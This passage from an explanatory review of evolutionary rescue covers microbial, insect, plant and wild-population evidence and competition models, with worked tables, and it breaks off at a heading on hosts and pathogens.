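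The decline slows once resistant cells make up a noticeable share of the total. Suppose a population starts with a billion sensitive cells and ten resistant ones, and every six hours the sensitive cells fall tenfold and the resistant cells grow tenfold:

| Hours | Sensitive cells | Resistant cells | Total | Change since the last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000,010 | |
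| 6 | 100,000,000 | 100 | 100,000,100 | 10-fold fall |
| 12 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,001,000 | 10-fold fall |
| 18 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 9.9-fold fall |
| 24 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 5-fold fall |
| 30 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 5-fold rise |

For 18 hours, the counts are almost identical to those of a doomed population, even though the resistant cells are multiplying throughout. The decline slows noticeably only in the last six hours before growth returns. The slowdown would appear about six hours earlier if the population started with 1,000 resistant cells instead of ten. This may be why Ramsayer and colleagues saw an early difference in the diverse populations, which started with more resistant cells.

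They also counted resistant cells directly. In the large wells, populations that shrank less between about 24 and 48 hours had a higher share of resistant cells at 48 hours. The correlation was 0.46, so this share accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the decline. If a researcher already knew which cells to look for, counting them would be a more direct warning than waiting for the total to change.

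The researchers compared the two groups after learning which populations had survived, which is easier than predicting the outcome in advance. They did not test a rule on new populations, such as predicting recovery when the decline slows by a certain amount. A slowing decline can also have other causes. Pharmacologists often see death rates fall during standard antibiotic tests and often attribute this to cells that tolerate the drug temporarily without inherited resistance. In that case, the population may still die out after its decline slows.

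### When two strains depend on each other

*Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of rescue that the simple models do not include. The experiment used two strains of *E. coli*, engineered so that each could not make one amino acid and had to get it from the other, so neither could grow alone in the medium. The researchers exposed 48 mixed populations to salt and another 48 to p-nitrophenol, a toxic chemical, for 20 cycles of growth and dilution, or about 80 generations.

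Population sizes fell by orders of magnitude, but 37 of the 48 populations recovered under salt and 41 under the chemical. The same strain survived in every recovered population, and the other disappeared. The survivor had regained the ability to grow without its partner, so rescue did not depend on both strains gaining a useful mutation, which would have made it difficult.

This mutation restored growth because the partnership itself made the bacteria more sensitive to stress. Ordinary *E. coli* that could make both amino acids did not decline under either treatment. Strains that had recovered from salt or the chemical grew no better under that stress than strains that had recovered from the other. Under salt, 14 of the 15 sequenced populations had a mutation in one of three genes that could plausibly bypass the missing step. No population had mutations in two of these genes, which makes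 sense if one was enough.

This counts as rescue if the concern is the one strain that recovered through heritable adaptation, but not if it is the partnership, which did not survive. Total cell counts alone would have shown a recovery in both cases, without revealing the loss of the other strain.

The high success rate may also be particular to this pair. The researchers had removed a single function from a bacterium whose other enzymes could partly replace it. Species that have long depended on each other may have lost many genes, so that no single mutation would let either live alone. The experiment shows that a population can escape a stress by losing its dependence on another, but not how often natural partners can do this.

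### How well the formulas fit

Most of the experiments test whether changing a variable makes rescue more or less likely. A stricter test compares the observed survival rate with the rate a formula predicts. Martin, Aguilée and colleagues (2013) did this in *The probability of evolutionary rescue* by extending Orr and Unckless's rescue formula to microbes. Their version allows for mutations with different effects, overlapping generations, and repeated drops in population size when researchers transfer the microbes. They compared its predictions with data from yeast and *Pseudomonas*.

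The formula reproduced how survival changed with starting population size. Martin and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative, and they estimated the chance of rescue per cell by fitting the formula to the same data. A good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than its height. If the mutation rate were wrong by a factor of three, a different estimate of the chance that each mutant establishes could offset the error.

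In a 2023 experiment, Danna Gifford and colleagues varied the share of mutators, bacteria that mutate unusually fast, in *E. coli* populations and exposed the populations to one or two antibiotics. According to Uecker and colleagues, Gifford's team matched its model carefully to the experiment, and the model's predictions agreed well with the observed resistance. Mutators made resistance to both drugs more likely, even when the researchers applied only one. In the model, mutations in the drugs' target genes were enough to explain the results, without the other changes the researchers had seen in some of the bacteria.

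Such close comparisons are rare, and some parts of the theory have hardly any experimental evidence. In the many-gene model, a population that can grow faster after adapting should survive more often. Uecker and colleagues know of no experiment that tests this. Such an experiment would be difficult because a richer medium that raises the growth of adapted cells may also slow the decline of unadapted ones and let them produce more mutants.

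The dilutions also make many experiments differ from the models. If a researcher dilutes a population a hundredfold at each transfer, one that grows only 50-fold between transfers halves in size each time, so it may be growing quite well and still be heading for extinction. Uecker and colleagues point out that the stress in many experiments would not cause a decline without the dilutions. The decline rate then depends partly on the transfer schedule, and a useful mutant can disappear because it was not in the sample transferred.

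### How much microbes can show

These experiments use some of the easiest populations to save. Microbes can number in the billions and breed quickly, and a single mutation is sometimes enough to save them, while a threatened animal may number in the hundreds and breed once a year. Alexander and colleagues note that HIV is likely to produce every possible single-letter mutation many times a day in an untreated patient. In plants and animals, a particular letter of the genome mutates in about one of every 100 million copies each generation. In a population of 1,000 individuals with two copies each, one particular change would therefore take about 50,000 generations to appear, on average.

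In Ramsayer and colleagues' small wells, 44 of 47 populations died out even though each contained hundreds of millions of cells, because the mutation they needed was too rare to be likely even among that many. In the formula for rescue by a single mutation, population size matters only in combination with the mutation rate and the chance that a mutant establishes. A billion bacteria that produce 0.1 useful mutants on average are in much the same position as a small animal population with a one-in-ten chance of containing a useful variant. Microbes are therefore a fair test of the formula, even though their populations are far larger than those of most threatened species.

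Researchers choose a stress and a starting population size at which some populations survive and others do not, because they would learn little if every population had the same fate. The resulting survival rates, such as 52% in one experiment or 77% in another, therefore do not show how often rescue happens in nature. The useful result is the difference in survival between treatments in the same experiment.

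Most of the experiments also resemble the single-mutation model more than the many-gene one, because asexual cells face one stress and a resistant type replaces a sensitive one. Stelkens and colleagues' yeast hybrids and Lachapelle and Bell's algae come closer to the many-gene case. Stelkens and colleagues cite evidence that more than 500 genes influence salt tolerance in yeast. But neither experiment measured the heritable variance and strength of selection needed to calculate how far numbers should fall and when they should recover. The microbial evidence therefore gives much weaker support to the Gomulkiewicz–Holt equations than to the single-mutation formula.

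Some researchers use whole communities to make their experiments more like nature. They take microbes from soil or lakes, expose them to different levels of a herbicide or acid, and then apply a level that was previously lethal. In one experiment, dispersal helped communities of soil bacteria and fungi recover, as it had helped yeast. In another, with microscopic animals feeding on algae, dispersal had no consistent effect on either group. Results from a single species may therefore not hold when other species are present.

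Field studies have realistic conditions but few replicates. Chevin and Bridle point out that extinction depends partly on chance, so estimating its probability requires many populations under the same conditions. Field researchers also can't control the environment, and they may have no unadapted population left to check whether the stress has eased.

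## Evidence from insects, plants and wild populations

Animals and plants breed more slowly than microbes, so they have fewer generations in which to adapt. Chevin and Bridle point out that microbes typically experience less environmental change per generation. If the climate warms by 0.03°C a year, a plant that takes five years to breed experiences 0.15°C of warming per generation, while a bacterium that divides every 40 minutes experiences about two millionths of a degree.

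To show that evolution rescued a wild population, researchers need evidence of four things:

1. The population was declining towards extinction.
2. A heritable trait changed during the decline.
3. That change caused the recovery.
4. The stress had not eased.

Evolutionary rescue is hard to establish in the field. A decline may be over before anyone starts counting, and poor adaptation does not prove that a population declined. Chevin and Bridle describe a Dutch population of great tits that laid their eggs at the wrong time and produced substantially fewer young, yet the population did not shrink. The surviving young faced less competition, so a larger share of them went on to breed. To link a recovery to heritable change, researchers have to follow a population for many generations. Natural stress also often has several causes, and one of them may fade unnoticed.

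Biologists therefore often infer rescue afterwards. They reason that a population must have adapted if it survived a stress severe enough to wipe out an unadapted one. This reasoning works fairly well for a pesticide or a pollutant, but less well for drought or warming.

### Flour beetles with and without evolution

The red flour beetle reproduces only sexually, and researchers can raise a new generation in the laboratory every five weeks. In *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load*, Stewart, Morris and colleagues (2017) moved beetles from wheat flour to corn flour and followed them for eight generations. Each population started with 10 or 40 beetles.

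They also prevented some populations from evolving. In each generation they counted the beetles in these control populations and replaced them with the same number from a large stock that lived on wheat. The numbers could rise and fall freely, but the beetles could not adapt to corn. The replacements spent one generation on corn flour first, so that their parents' diet would not give them an advantage.

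On the poorest food, 93% of the small control populations went extinct, compared with 67% of the small populations that could evolve. Among the larger populations, 59% of the controls went extinct, compared with 37% of those that could evolve. Out of every 100 small populations, about 33 survived with evolution and seven without it, so at least 26 of the 33 survivors owed their survival to evolution. For the larger populations, the same calculation gives at least 22 of 63. Up to two-thirds of those 63 might have lasted eight generations without evolving, but they would have looked like rescues if there had been no controls.

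On a slightly richer corn diet, only one population died out, and it was a small control. Evolution made the beetles grow faster on this diet for a few generations, but almost none of the populations needed rescue.

On both diets, evolving populations outgrew the controls early on, then declined to about the same size as the controls by the eighth generation. Stewart and colleagues suspected that the cause was genetic load, the fitness a population loses by carrying harmful variants. In a small population, chance and inbreeding can make such variants common.

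They tested this by mixing beetles from separate evolving populations, which had probably accumulated different harmful variants. Growth improved on both diets. On the poorest food, the mixed populations grew while the controls were still shrinking, so the beetles had adapted to corn after all. On the richer diet, the benefit of adaptation was by then almost equal to the harm from genetic load, which would explain why the evolving populations had lost their early lead over the controls.

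The researchers had no genetic data to confirm that inbreeding had increased, and they had too few survivors on the poorest food to keep an unmixed group for comparison. Still, the experiment is a reason not to declare rescue early. A population can adapt to its new environment, start growing and then decline again because it was small for too long.

### The effect of a past bottleneck

A population can also carry this damage from an earlier decline. In *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues (2023) put 80 flour beetle populations on a poor corn diet for six generations. Some came directly from a large, diverse stock. The others had been through a bottleneck, a temporary drop to very low numbers. In the strong bottleneck, two beetles founded each of two successive generations; in the intermediate one, two founded the first and six founded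 the second. The bottlenecked populations then had six generations on good food to recover before the experiment, which every population entered with 100 beetles.

| History | Populations | Extinct within six generations | Lowest average size of survivors | Offspring per adult at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 23 | 0 | 96 | 2.6 |
| Intermediate bottleneck | 23 | 5 (22%) | 65 | 1.7 |
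| Strong bottleneck | 34 | 8 (24%) | 60 | 1.9 |

Starting size alone is a poor guide to which populations are in danger, because two populations of 100 can differ greatly in their ability to adapt. The experiment can't separate the two likely causes of this difference, lost variation and inbreeding. It also couldn't distinguish the effects of the two bottlenecks, although they may differ moderately.

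The diverse populations may still have had some risk of extinction, even though the table shows zero extinctions. If each had a 12% risk, all 23 would still survive about one time in 20. It is also unclear whether evolution rescued them, because their average size hardly dropped below 100 and this experiment had no controls that could not evolve. The results are better evidence that a past bottleneck raises the risk of extinction than that evolution prevented extinction.

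In both experiments, the beetles must have relied mainly on genetic variation they already had, because a few dozen or a hundred insects produce very few useful mutations in six or eight generations. Small populations that start with enough variation can therefore evolve fast enough to persist, even without the huge supply of mutants that bacteria have.

### A projection for a mountain plant

For most plants, an experiment over this many generations would take decades, so researchers use models instead. The snowmelt model described earlier, from *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population*, concerns scarlet gilia, a Rocky Mountain wildflower. In the model, an evolving population falls to about 20 plants and then recovers, unless it dies out by chance first. Nobody has observed such a decline or recovery, and with a generation time of five years, the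 low point would come about 170 to 220 years after the change.

The projection also assumes that every year is as bad as 2012, the worst year on record for these plants, and that selection is always as strong as in 2010, when it was the strongest in 12 years of measurements. With average selection, only about 10% of the simulated populations survived.

A second, more realistic version of the model projects two real populations separately, with snow melting 0.2 days earlier each year, as it has since the 1980s. One, a hybrid population, is already shrinking. Without evolution, it falls below two plants in 2128, and evolution of the leaf trait postpones this only to 2138. If the plants can also adjust their leaves to each year's conditions, the population never falls below ten and starts growing again in 2202. When the model includes random weather and chance deaths, the population's probability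 of rescue is about 60%.

The other population is growing now but is projected to start declining by 2045, and neither evolution nor plasticity is projected to save it. The forecasts differ because selection responds differently to early snowmelt at the two sites. At the hybrid site, that response was not statistically significant, so the evidence for the more hopeful forecast is weak. However, the model includes only one trait, and evolution in other traits could improve the prospects of both populations.

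### Pesticide resistance

Pesticide resistance provides the strongest inferred cases of evolutionary rescue in the field. Farmers often keep spraying, so the stress continues. Researchers can breed resistant insects to confirm that the resistance is heritable, and expose non-resistant ones to the same dose to see whether it still kills them.

*Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* lists several reasons why pests are favourable cases for evolutionary rescue. They tend to have large, fast-growing populations, and many have survived earlier pesticides. Resistance usually depends on one or a few genes with large effects, so a single mutation can be enough. Selection is very strong, since field doses commonly kill more than half of the non-resistant pests.

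It is harder to show that a pest population would have died out without resistance. The model in the same article helps to explain why. Suppose ten million insects can at most double their numbers each generation, and one in 100 million acquires a resistance mutation. The following figures come from the model's equations:

- **A spray that kills 44%.** The survivors can still replace themselves, so the population settles at about 3.6 million. A resistance mutation arises about once every 28 generations, and eventually one spreads.
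- **A spray that kills 80%.** The survivors can't replace themselves. The population produces an average of only 0.16 resistance mutations before it dies out, so its chance of rescue is at most 15%.

Resistance is almost inevitable with the weaker spray, but it is not rescue under the stricter definition because the population was never going to die out. With the stronger spray, resistance would be a true rescue, but extinction is much more likely. Some of the resistance that farmers see may therefore be ordinary adaptation in pests that would have survived anyway. Insects arriving from unsprayed fields can also keep a population going while resistance spreads.

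### Killifish in polluted estuaries

The Atlantic killifish, a small fish, lives in coastal marshes in eastern North America, some of them badly polluted. *Evolutionary responses of marine organisms to urbanized seascapes* describes populations that have independently evolved heritable tolerance to heavy metals and industrial chemicals. Chance is unlikely to have produced the same kind of tolerance several times, so their repeated evolution of it is good evidence of natural selection.

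According to *When evolution is the solution to pollution*, killifish are like pests in being abundant and genetically variable. They also stay within small home ranges, which helps a population adapt to its own estuary. The useful variants were probably present before the pollution. *Independently evolved pollution resistance in four killifish populations* reports that a few variants of large effect explain most of the resistance.

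The evidence of heritable change is therefore strong, and the fish live in polluted water, so their survival does not depend on the pollution having gone away. The evidence that they were declining towards extinction is weaker. Evolutionary biologists studying a drought-stricken wildflower, discussed next, count killifish among the best evidence for rescue outside the laboratory, but note that such studies connect genetic change to population numbers only indirectly. A fish this abundant might have suffered heavy losses without coming close to extinction, so rescue is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

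### The scarlet monkeyflower

The scarlet monkeyflower, which grows beside streams from Mexico to Oregon, is the most complete wild case and has better data on population growth. From 2012 to 2015, it went through California's most extreme four-year drought in more than 10,000 years. Anstett, Anstett and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought*, followed 19 populations before, during and after the drought. The figures below come from an earlier version, the 2024 preprint *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*.

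The researchers recorded how many plants survived, grew and reproduced each year, and used these records to calculate population growth rates. Fifteen of the 19 populations were on course to decline during the drought, and the decline was worse where winters were drier. This meets the first requirement reasonably well, although calculated growth rates are less direct evidence than counts, and the declines might not have ended in extinction.

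To test for heritable change, the researchers looked for genetic variants that were more common in historically hot or dry places, then tracked 374 of them in 11 populations from 2010 to 2016. In three populations, the frequency of drought-associated variants increased by more than chance would explain. In some of the others, these variants became less common, perhaps because plants there survive drought in a different way.

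After the drought, 14 of the 19 populations had growth rates above replacement. Populations in which the drought variants had increased more tended to grow faster, and this accounted for 46% of the differences in growth. Genetic diversity across the whole genome did not predict recovery. These results suggest that evolution contributed to the recovery, but the genetic comparisons cover at most 11 populations, and something else about the sites could have affected both evolution and growth.

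The fourth requirement is the hardest to show because the drought ended. The researchers found no sign that populations recovered better where the weather afterwards was wetter or cooler than usual, which makes it less likely that weather explains the differences in recovery. But this does not show that any of the populations would have grown if the drought had continued. Their situation resembles the earlier hypothetical case in which a hardier variant keeps a population alive until the rains return.

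A better test would be to plant seeds from before and after the drought side by side in dry conditions and compare their population growth. Researchers have done part of this. Anstett, Branch and Angert (2021), in *Regional differences in rapid evolution during severe drought*, grew plants from 11 populations in wet and dry greenhouse conditions and found that traits had evolved differently in different regions. Vtipil and Sheth (2020), in *A resurrection study reveals limited evolution of phenology*, expected plants to have evolved to flower earlier, which would let them set seed before the driest months, but found that the plants had not done so. Both studies measured traits but did not test whether a population could replace itself.

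In the preprint's abstract, the researchers claimed to demonstrate evolutionary rescue in the wild, but in the published abstract they claimed only to demonstrate "the possibility" of it. UBC went further in its press release, *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026), announcing the first proof in the wild that plants can evolve fast enough to rebound from extreme drought. The published abstract's wording fits the evidence better, because there is strong evidence that evolution helped the monkeyflower populations recover, but it doesn't prove that they would have died out otherwise.

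### Populations that died out

Three of the 19 monkeyflower populations disappeared and had not returned by the end of the study. Biologists know about these losses only because they were already monitoring the sites. Populations that die out unobserved are harder to study than those that adapt and survive, so a list of known cases makes rescue look more common than it is.

Researchers can avoid this bias by setting up many populations and recording what happens to all of them. Wu, Bellagio and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid adaptation and extinction in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments of Arabidopsis*, did this with thale cress, a small annual plant. They sowed 12 trays at each of 43 sites in Europe, the Middle East and the United States, and did not water or shelter the plants. Each tray received about 15,000 seeds, in the same mixture of 231 strains from across the species' native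 range.

Practical problems ended the experiment at seven sites. At six of the remaining 36, every population died within a few months, possibly because of extreme weather. At most of the other 30, the same genetic variants became more common or less common in separate trays, which indicates natural selection rather than chance. But some populations at the warmest sites later went extinct, even though they had started with far more genetic variation than a natural population normally has.

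In warm gardens, populations that survived had tended to evolve in similar ways early on, while those that died out had first shown erratic genetic changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that selection may have been too extreme for the plants to adapt. Falling numbers could also have caused the erratic changes, because chance has a larger effect on which genetic variants survive when few plants are left. The experiment had no comparison populations that were prevented from evolving, so it can't show how many of the surviving populations would have died out without evolution.

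An extreme event may also leave survivors less able to cope with the next one. In *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes*, Heinen, Thakur and colleagues (2025) argue that heatwaves and droughts are too unpredictable for many species to adapt to, and that these events remove genetic variation by killing many individuals. The monkeyflower preprint does not establish whether the surviving populations are now better or worse prepared for another drought.

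Slow-breeding species have a further disadvantage. In the monkeyflower press release (reprinted in Scientific Frontline, 2026), the ecologist Amy Angert asks which species will respond like the monkeyflower and which will be more like Douglas fir or red cedar. A four-year drought lasts only a small fraction of a generation for these trees. It can kill the less tolerant ones, but the survivors' offspring may need decades to mature and replace them, and more droughts can strike before then.

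## When the threat is a competitor that also adapts

When a competing species causes a population to decline, the decline can reinforce itself, because the competitor can grow by using the food and space that the shrinking population leaves. A drought, by contrast, does not become more severe because a plant population is shrinking. The competitor can also evolve, so the declining population may have to adapt to a species that is changing too.

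### A model of two competitors

The standard description of two competing species is the Lotka–Volterra model, named after two mathematicians of the 1920s. If N is the number of losers and M the number of winners, their growth rates per generation are

Loser: ρ × [1 − (N + αM)/K]

Winner: ρ × [1 − (M + βN)/K]

Both species have the same carrying capacity, K, and the same growth rate, ρ (rho), when they have plenty of room. The competition coefficient α (alpha) measures how much one winner harms the losers. If α is 1.4, adding one winner slows the losers' growth as much as adding 1.4 losers would. Similarly, β (beta) measures how much one loser harms the winners.

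The loser's growth therefore depends on how many winners there are. With a carrying capacity of 100,000 and an α of 1.4, a few losers can still increase among 50,000 winners, but they decline once the winners exceed about 71,000. Culling enough winners would stop the decline, but like a recovery after rain, this would not be evolutionary rescue, because it requires no evolution.

When the winners fill the habitat and the losers are rare, the losers' growth rate is close to ρ(1 − α). They decline if α is above one, so adaptation can save them only by bringing α below one before they go extinct.

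Suppose α falls from a starting value towards a final value, and the gap between them shrinks at rate λ. While the losers are rare, their growth rate follows the same path as in the Gomulkiewicz–Holt model. The decline rate, r, is ρ times the amount by which α starts above one, and the adapted growth rate, g, is ρ times the amount by which α ends below one. The earlier condition for rescue, ln(N₀/Nc) > D, therefore still applies. This conclusion is derived from the two sets of equations, not taken from a published result, and it holds only if the winner does not change.

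The following cases are illustrations, not estimates for any real species. In each, 1,000 losers start among 100,000 winners, with ρ and β both at 0.5. The two cases with adaptation differ only in how fast α falls. In both, it falls from 1.4 towards 0.8, which gives an r of 0.2 and a g of 0.1.

| Generation | Losers, fast adaptation (λ = 0.1) | Losers, slow adaptation (λ = 0.01) | Losers, no adaptation |
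|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 155 | 135 |
| 30 | 1,100 | 8 | 2 |
| 50 | 5,900 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 32,000 | 0 | 0 |

With fast adaptation, the gap halves every seven generations and α drops below one at generation 11, when about 400 losers remain. With slow adaptation, the gap halves every 69 generations, so α would not reach one until generation 110, but fewer than one loser remains after about generation 51. Without adaptation, this happens at about generation 35, so slow adaptation delays it by only 16 generations. If the critical size were 50, the gap would have to halve at least every 23 generations.

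Even a species that isn't evolving can shrink another species' population faster than it adapts. Nakajima and Boggs (2015), in *Fine-Grained Distribution of a Non-Native Resource Can Alter the Population Dynamics*, simulated a Rocky Mountain butterfly that sometimes lays its eggs on a non-native weed, where all the larvae die. The weed is a trap for the butterfly, not a competitor. A gene variant that makes females accept the weed started at a frequency of 50%. Over 100 generations, the number of females fell by an average of 1.1% a generation, while the variant's frequency fell by only 0.3% a generation.

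At those rates, the population loses two-thirds of its females while the variant falls only to 37%. Without the weed, the simulated population held steady (g in the rescue condition was about zero), so even complete adaptation would have stopped the decline without reversing it.

### Three outcomes

In the two-species model, the final value of α determines what adaptation can achieve, provided that the losers survive long enough to reach it. With β still at 0.5, the equations give these long-run numbers:

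| Final α | Losers | Winners | Outcome for the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 | They regain all their former numbers |
| 0.2 | 89,000 | 56,000 | They regain most of them |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83,000 | They persist at lower numbers beside the winners |
| 1.1 | 0 | 100,000 | They only decline more slowly |

An α of zero would mean that the losers no longer depended on anything the winners use. At 0.8, the losers stop declining, and they could recover if some accident made them rare again. One winner still harms them more than one loser harms the winners, and the winners outnumber them by two and a half to one. At 1.1, the losers' decline slows from 18% a generation to 5%, but they still go extinct.

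*Horizontal gene transfer is predicted to overcome the diversity limit* applies similar equations to microbes and finds that stronger competition narrows the range of growth rates at which two species can coexist. Adaptation that weakens competition can therefore help a losing species more than adaptation that speeds up its growth.

Bacteria can persist alongside a faster-growing competitor without catching up. In a laboratory experiment on *E. coli*, a single ancestral strain gave rise to types that then coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, although one grows more slowly than the other. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, traced this to how the cells use their food. The fast type grows quickly on glucose but releases acetate as waste, and it is slow to switch to acetate when the glucose runs out.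 The slower type switches sooner and lives partly on the acetate that the fast type releases.

Relative fitness alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose two equally numerous species are spreading into empty habitat, one growing by 5% a generation and the other by 1%. After 100 generations, the slower one has fallen from half of the total to 2%, yet its numbers have nearly tripled. This growth can't continue once the habitat is full. The slower species then persists only if its numbers can grow when it is rare and the faster one is at full abundance. It does not have to match the faster species' numbers, maximum growth rate or harm to its competitor.

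A species may not always need a different niche from its competitor to persist. *Rapid evolution allows coexistence of highly divergent lineages within the same niche* (Ward and Collins, 2022) describes a computer model of marine microbes in which a steady stream of heritable changes could weaken competitive exclusion and let very different lineages share a niche. However, the coexisting types were nearly equal in fitness, so this mechanism is unlikely to save a species with a large disadvantage.

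### When the winner keeps improving

If the winner also evolves, its improvements push α back up. Suppose they add an amount w to α each generation, while the loser still closes its gap at the rate λ. α then settles at

final α without the winner's improvements + w/λ

This has the same form as the steady lag behind a moving optimum. With fast adaptation (λ = 0.1) and a final α of 0.8, the losers can persist only if w is below 0.02. If w is 0.01, α settles at 0.9, and the losers fall to about 300 individuals before recovering to about 18,000 instead of 33,000. If w is 0.03, α settles at 1.1 and the losers die out.

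Once α has settled, the loser improves at the same rate as the winner in both cases, so whether it persists depends on how far behind it is when the rates become equal.

Winning competitors evolve in response to the species they displace. In *Presence of a resident species aids invader evolution*, Lachapelle, Bestion and colleagues found that an invading species of microscopic algae evolved better in a physiologically challenging environment when a locally adapted species was already there.

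### When competition speeds adaptation

A competitor reduces a declining population's size and therefore its supply of mutations, but it can also strengthen selection on that population. Osmond and de Mazancourt (2015), in *How Competition Affects Evolutionary Rescue*, worked out which effect is larger after a sudden environmental change. In their model, k is the number of individuals that the environment could support at the population's current average trait value, and the competitor reduces that number by C, to k − C.

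The speed of adaptation is proportional to the number of individuals times the strength of selection. A competitor therefore speeds adaptation only if

strength of selection with the competitor > k/(k − C) × strength of selection without it

A competitor that halves the loser's population speeds up the loser's adaptation only if it also more than doubles the strength of selection. If it cuts the population by 90%, it has to make selection more than ten times as strong.

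For example, suppose the environment supports 1,000 individuals of a species, and each small step in the trait towards the new optimum would raise that number by 10. A competitor lowers the number by 500. If this loss is the same whatever the species' trait value, selection is no stronger than before and adaptation slows to half its speed. The competitor speeds up adaptation only if each step also reduces the loss by more than 10. This could happen if the new optimum involves eating seeds that the competitor can't crack. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes such a competitor as pushing the species towards its optimum.

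A competitor can also hinder adaptation if it already uses the resources that the declining population would need to evolve to use. It may then weaken selection for the trait value that the physical environment favours, or even reverse it, so that the population evolves away from that value. Both effects may have occurred in Darwin's finches.

In the model, faster adaptation cannot rescue a population if competition would keep it at or below the critical size even when it was perfectly adapted. The timing of competition also matters. If pollution kills most of a species' competitors, the species' own survivors may have plenty of food. A food shortage, however, makes competition strongest when the population is worst adapted.

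The model assumes that evolution is slow enough for the population to remain at the number its environment can support. It therefore suits a species with a reduced food supply better than one that is declining rapidly. It also allows competition to vary over time without modeling the competitor's evolution.

In the one direct experimental test in algae that Uecker and colleagues describe, a competing species made rescue from high salt less likely. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* models two species under the same stress that help each other grow but also compete for resources when they are numerous. If one adapts first, its growing population takes resources from the other, which declines faster and has less time to produce a rescue mutant.

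### Does the rare or the common species adapt faster?

The winning population has more individuals in which useful mutations can arise. But the losing population may face much stronger selection to compete with its rival, because its members meet that rival constantly, while most members of the winning population meet only each other.

A simple calculation, again not a published result, compares the two effects. If 100,000 winners and 1,000 losers mix at random, about 99% of any animal's encounters are with winners. A mutation that helps a loser compete against winners is therefore useful in 99% of its encounters, while one that helps a winner compete against losers is useful in only 1%. If a mutation's chance of establishing is proportional to its benefit, each mutation is about 100 times as likely to establish in the losers. But the winners produce 100 times as many mutations, so the two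 effects cancel, as they do at any other ratio of winners to losers.

Other differences between the two populations therefore determine which one adapts faster. If both already contain plenty of variation, the losing competitor has the advantage. Adaptation then depends on heritable variance and the strength of selection, and a recently reduced population may have kept most of its variance.

If adaptation has to wait for new mutations, the winner has the advantage. As in the single-mutation model, decline lowers a mutation's chance of establishing. A mutation that raises the growth rate by 0.25 in a population declining at 0.2 has only a fifth of its usual chance. The loser's mutation also has to arise before the loser dies out, a limit the winner doesn't face. Some mutations, such as those that improve how individuals use food, help the winner's members compete against their own species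 as well as against the loser. For these mutations, weaker selection doesn't offset the winner's larger supply.

Common species can also lose defences they no longer need. In *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering*, Wittmann and Fukami (2018) modelled two species that harm each other, for example with toxins, in a landscape of many small patches. Each species has a sensitive type and a resistant type, and resistance lowers fitness when the rival is absent. As a species becomes common, its members rarely meet the rival, so the sensitive type takes over.

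Suppose full resistance lowers fitness by 10%, and a sensitive individual would lose 50% of its fitness if every neighbour belonged to the other species. If one resistant newcomer of the other species joins three sensitive residents, its fitness is 0.9. The newcomer makes up a quarter of the patch, which lowers each resident's fitness to 0.875, so the rare species increases its share. In a patch of ten, the newcomer makes up only a tenth, so the residents' fitness is 0.95 and the rare species' share falls.

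This recovery depends on variation within the species. A rare species with no resistant individuals left can't return, and in the model two species without such variation could never both recover from rarity. Wittmann and Fukami also keep every patch full, so they show a rare species regaining its share of the landscape, not a population reversing a decline in total numbers.

### Experiments with competing species

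*Selection, Spatial Distribution, and the Coexistence of Competing Fly Species* (David Pimentel and colleagues, 1965) describes the classic experiment on a rare species overtaking a common one. House flies and blowflies competed for the same food in a cage of 16 connected compartments. House flies dominated for many months and the blowflies became rare. Then the blowflies increased, and eventually the house flies died out. The researchers tested blowflies from the cage against house flies and found that these blowflies competed better than unselected ones.

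The compartments mattered because they slowed the process. In Ayala's *Competition experiments between Drosophila species*, each population began with 200 flies from each of two fruit fly species in a half-pint milk bottle, and the losing species was gone within 5 to 12 weeks. Those few generations leave evolution little time to change the outcome.

The tests on blowflies from the cage are good evidence of heritable change, but they do not show that the blowflies would have died out without it. The house flies' extinction also counts against any general rule that rarity brings recovery, because once they became the rare species, they should have faced the same strong selection that had favoured the blowflies.

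A more recent field experiment measured how evolution affected population sizes by comparing populations that could evolve in response to competition with populations in which researchers disrupted that response. In *Effects of rapid evolution on species coexistence* (2019), Hart, Turcotte and Levine used two floating pond plants, common duckweed and greater duckweed, which reproduce asexually every three to seven days. Over 10 to 15 generations, competition changed which genotypes were common in one of the species. This brought the numbers of the two species closer together but did not change whether they could coexist.

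Evolution changed population sizes within a single growing season, so it can act fast enough to affect competition between species. This is encouraging but limited evidence for rescue, because neither plant needed to evolve to avoid extinction, and a smaller difference in their numbers doesn't show that evolution can reverse a decline.

Wild populations can also become better at resisting invaders. Germain, Srivastava and Angert, in *Evolution of an inferior competitor increases resistance to biological invasion*, found that populations of a native Californian grass had evolved to withstand competition from a dominant European one. The native grass did not seem to have done this by moving into a different niche, which is how classic theory expects competitors to adapt. Comparisons between wild populations need some caution, however, because traits that affect competition may also evolve when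 no competitor is present, as *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence* points out.

In an outdoor experiment described in Washington State University's *Rapid evolution may help species adapt to climate change and competition* (2021), fruit flies also adapted rapidly to an invading competitor, and this adaptation affected how they coped with a stressful climate. Adapting to a rival may therefore make a species better or worse at surviving its next threat.

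Experiments with viruses come closer to rescue from competitive exclusion. In a 2015 study that Uecker and colleagues review, a virus that specialised in one type of bacterium competed with a generalist that could infect more types. Evolution could save the specialist only if the share of bacteria it couldn't infect was small enough, because otherwise the generalist's advantage was too great.

How the winner competes may matter as much as the size of its advantage. In Van Dyken's 2020 model, an invader spreads across the range of a resident species. If the invader wins by using resources more effectively, the residents are more likely to be rescued when the invasion is slow, and their chances also depend strongly on the size of their range. If it wins by attacking or poisoning them, rescue is less likely overall, and slowing the invasion does not help.

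### Hosts and pathogens

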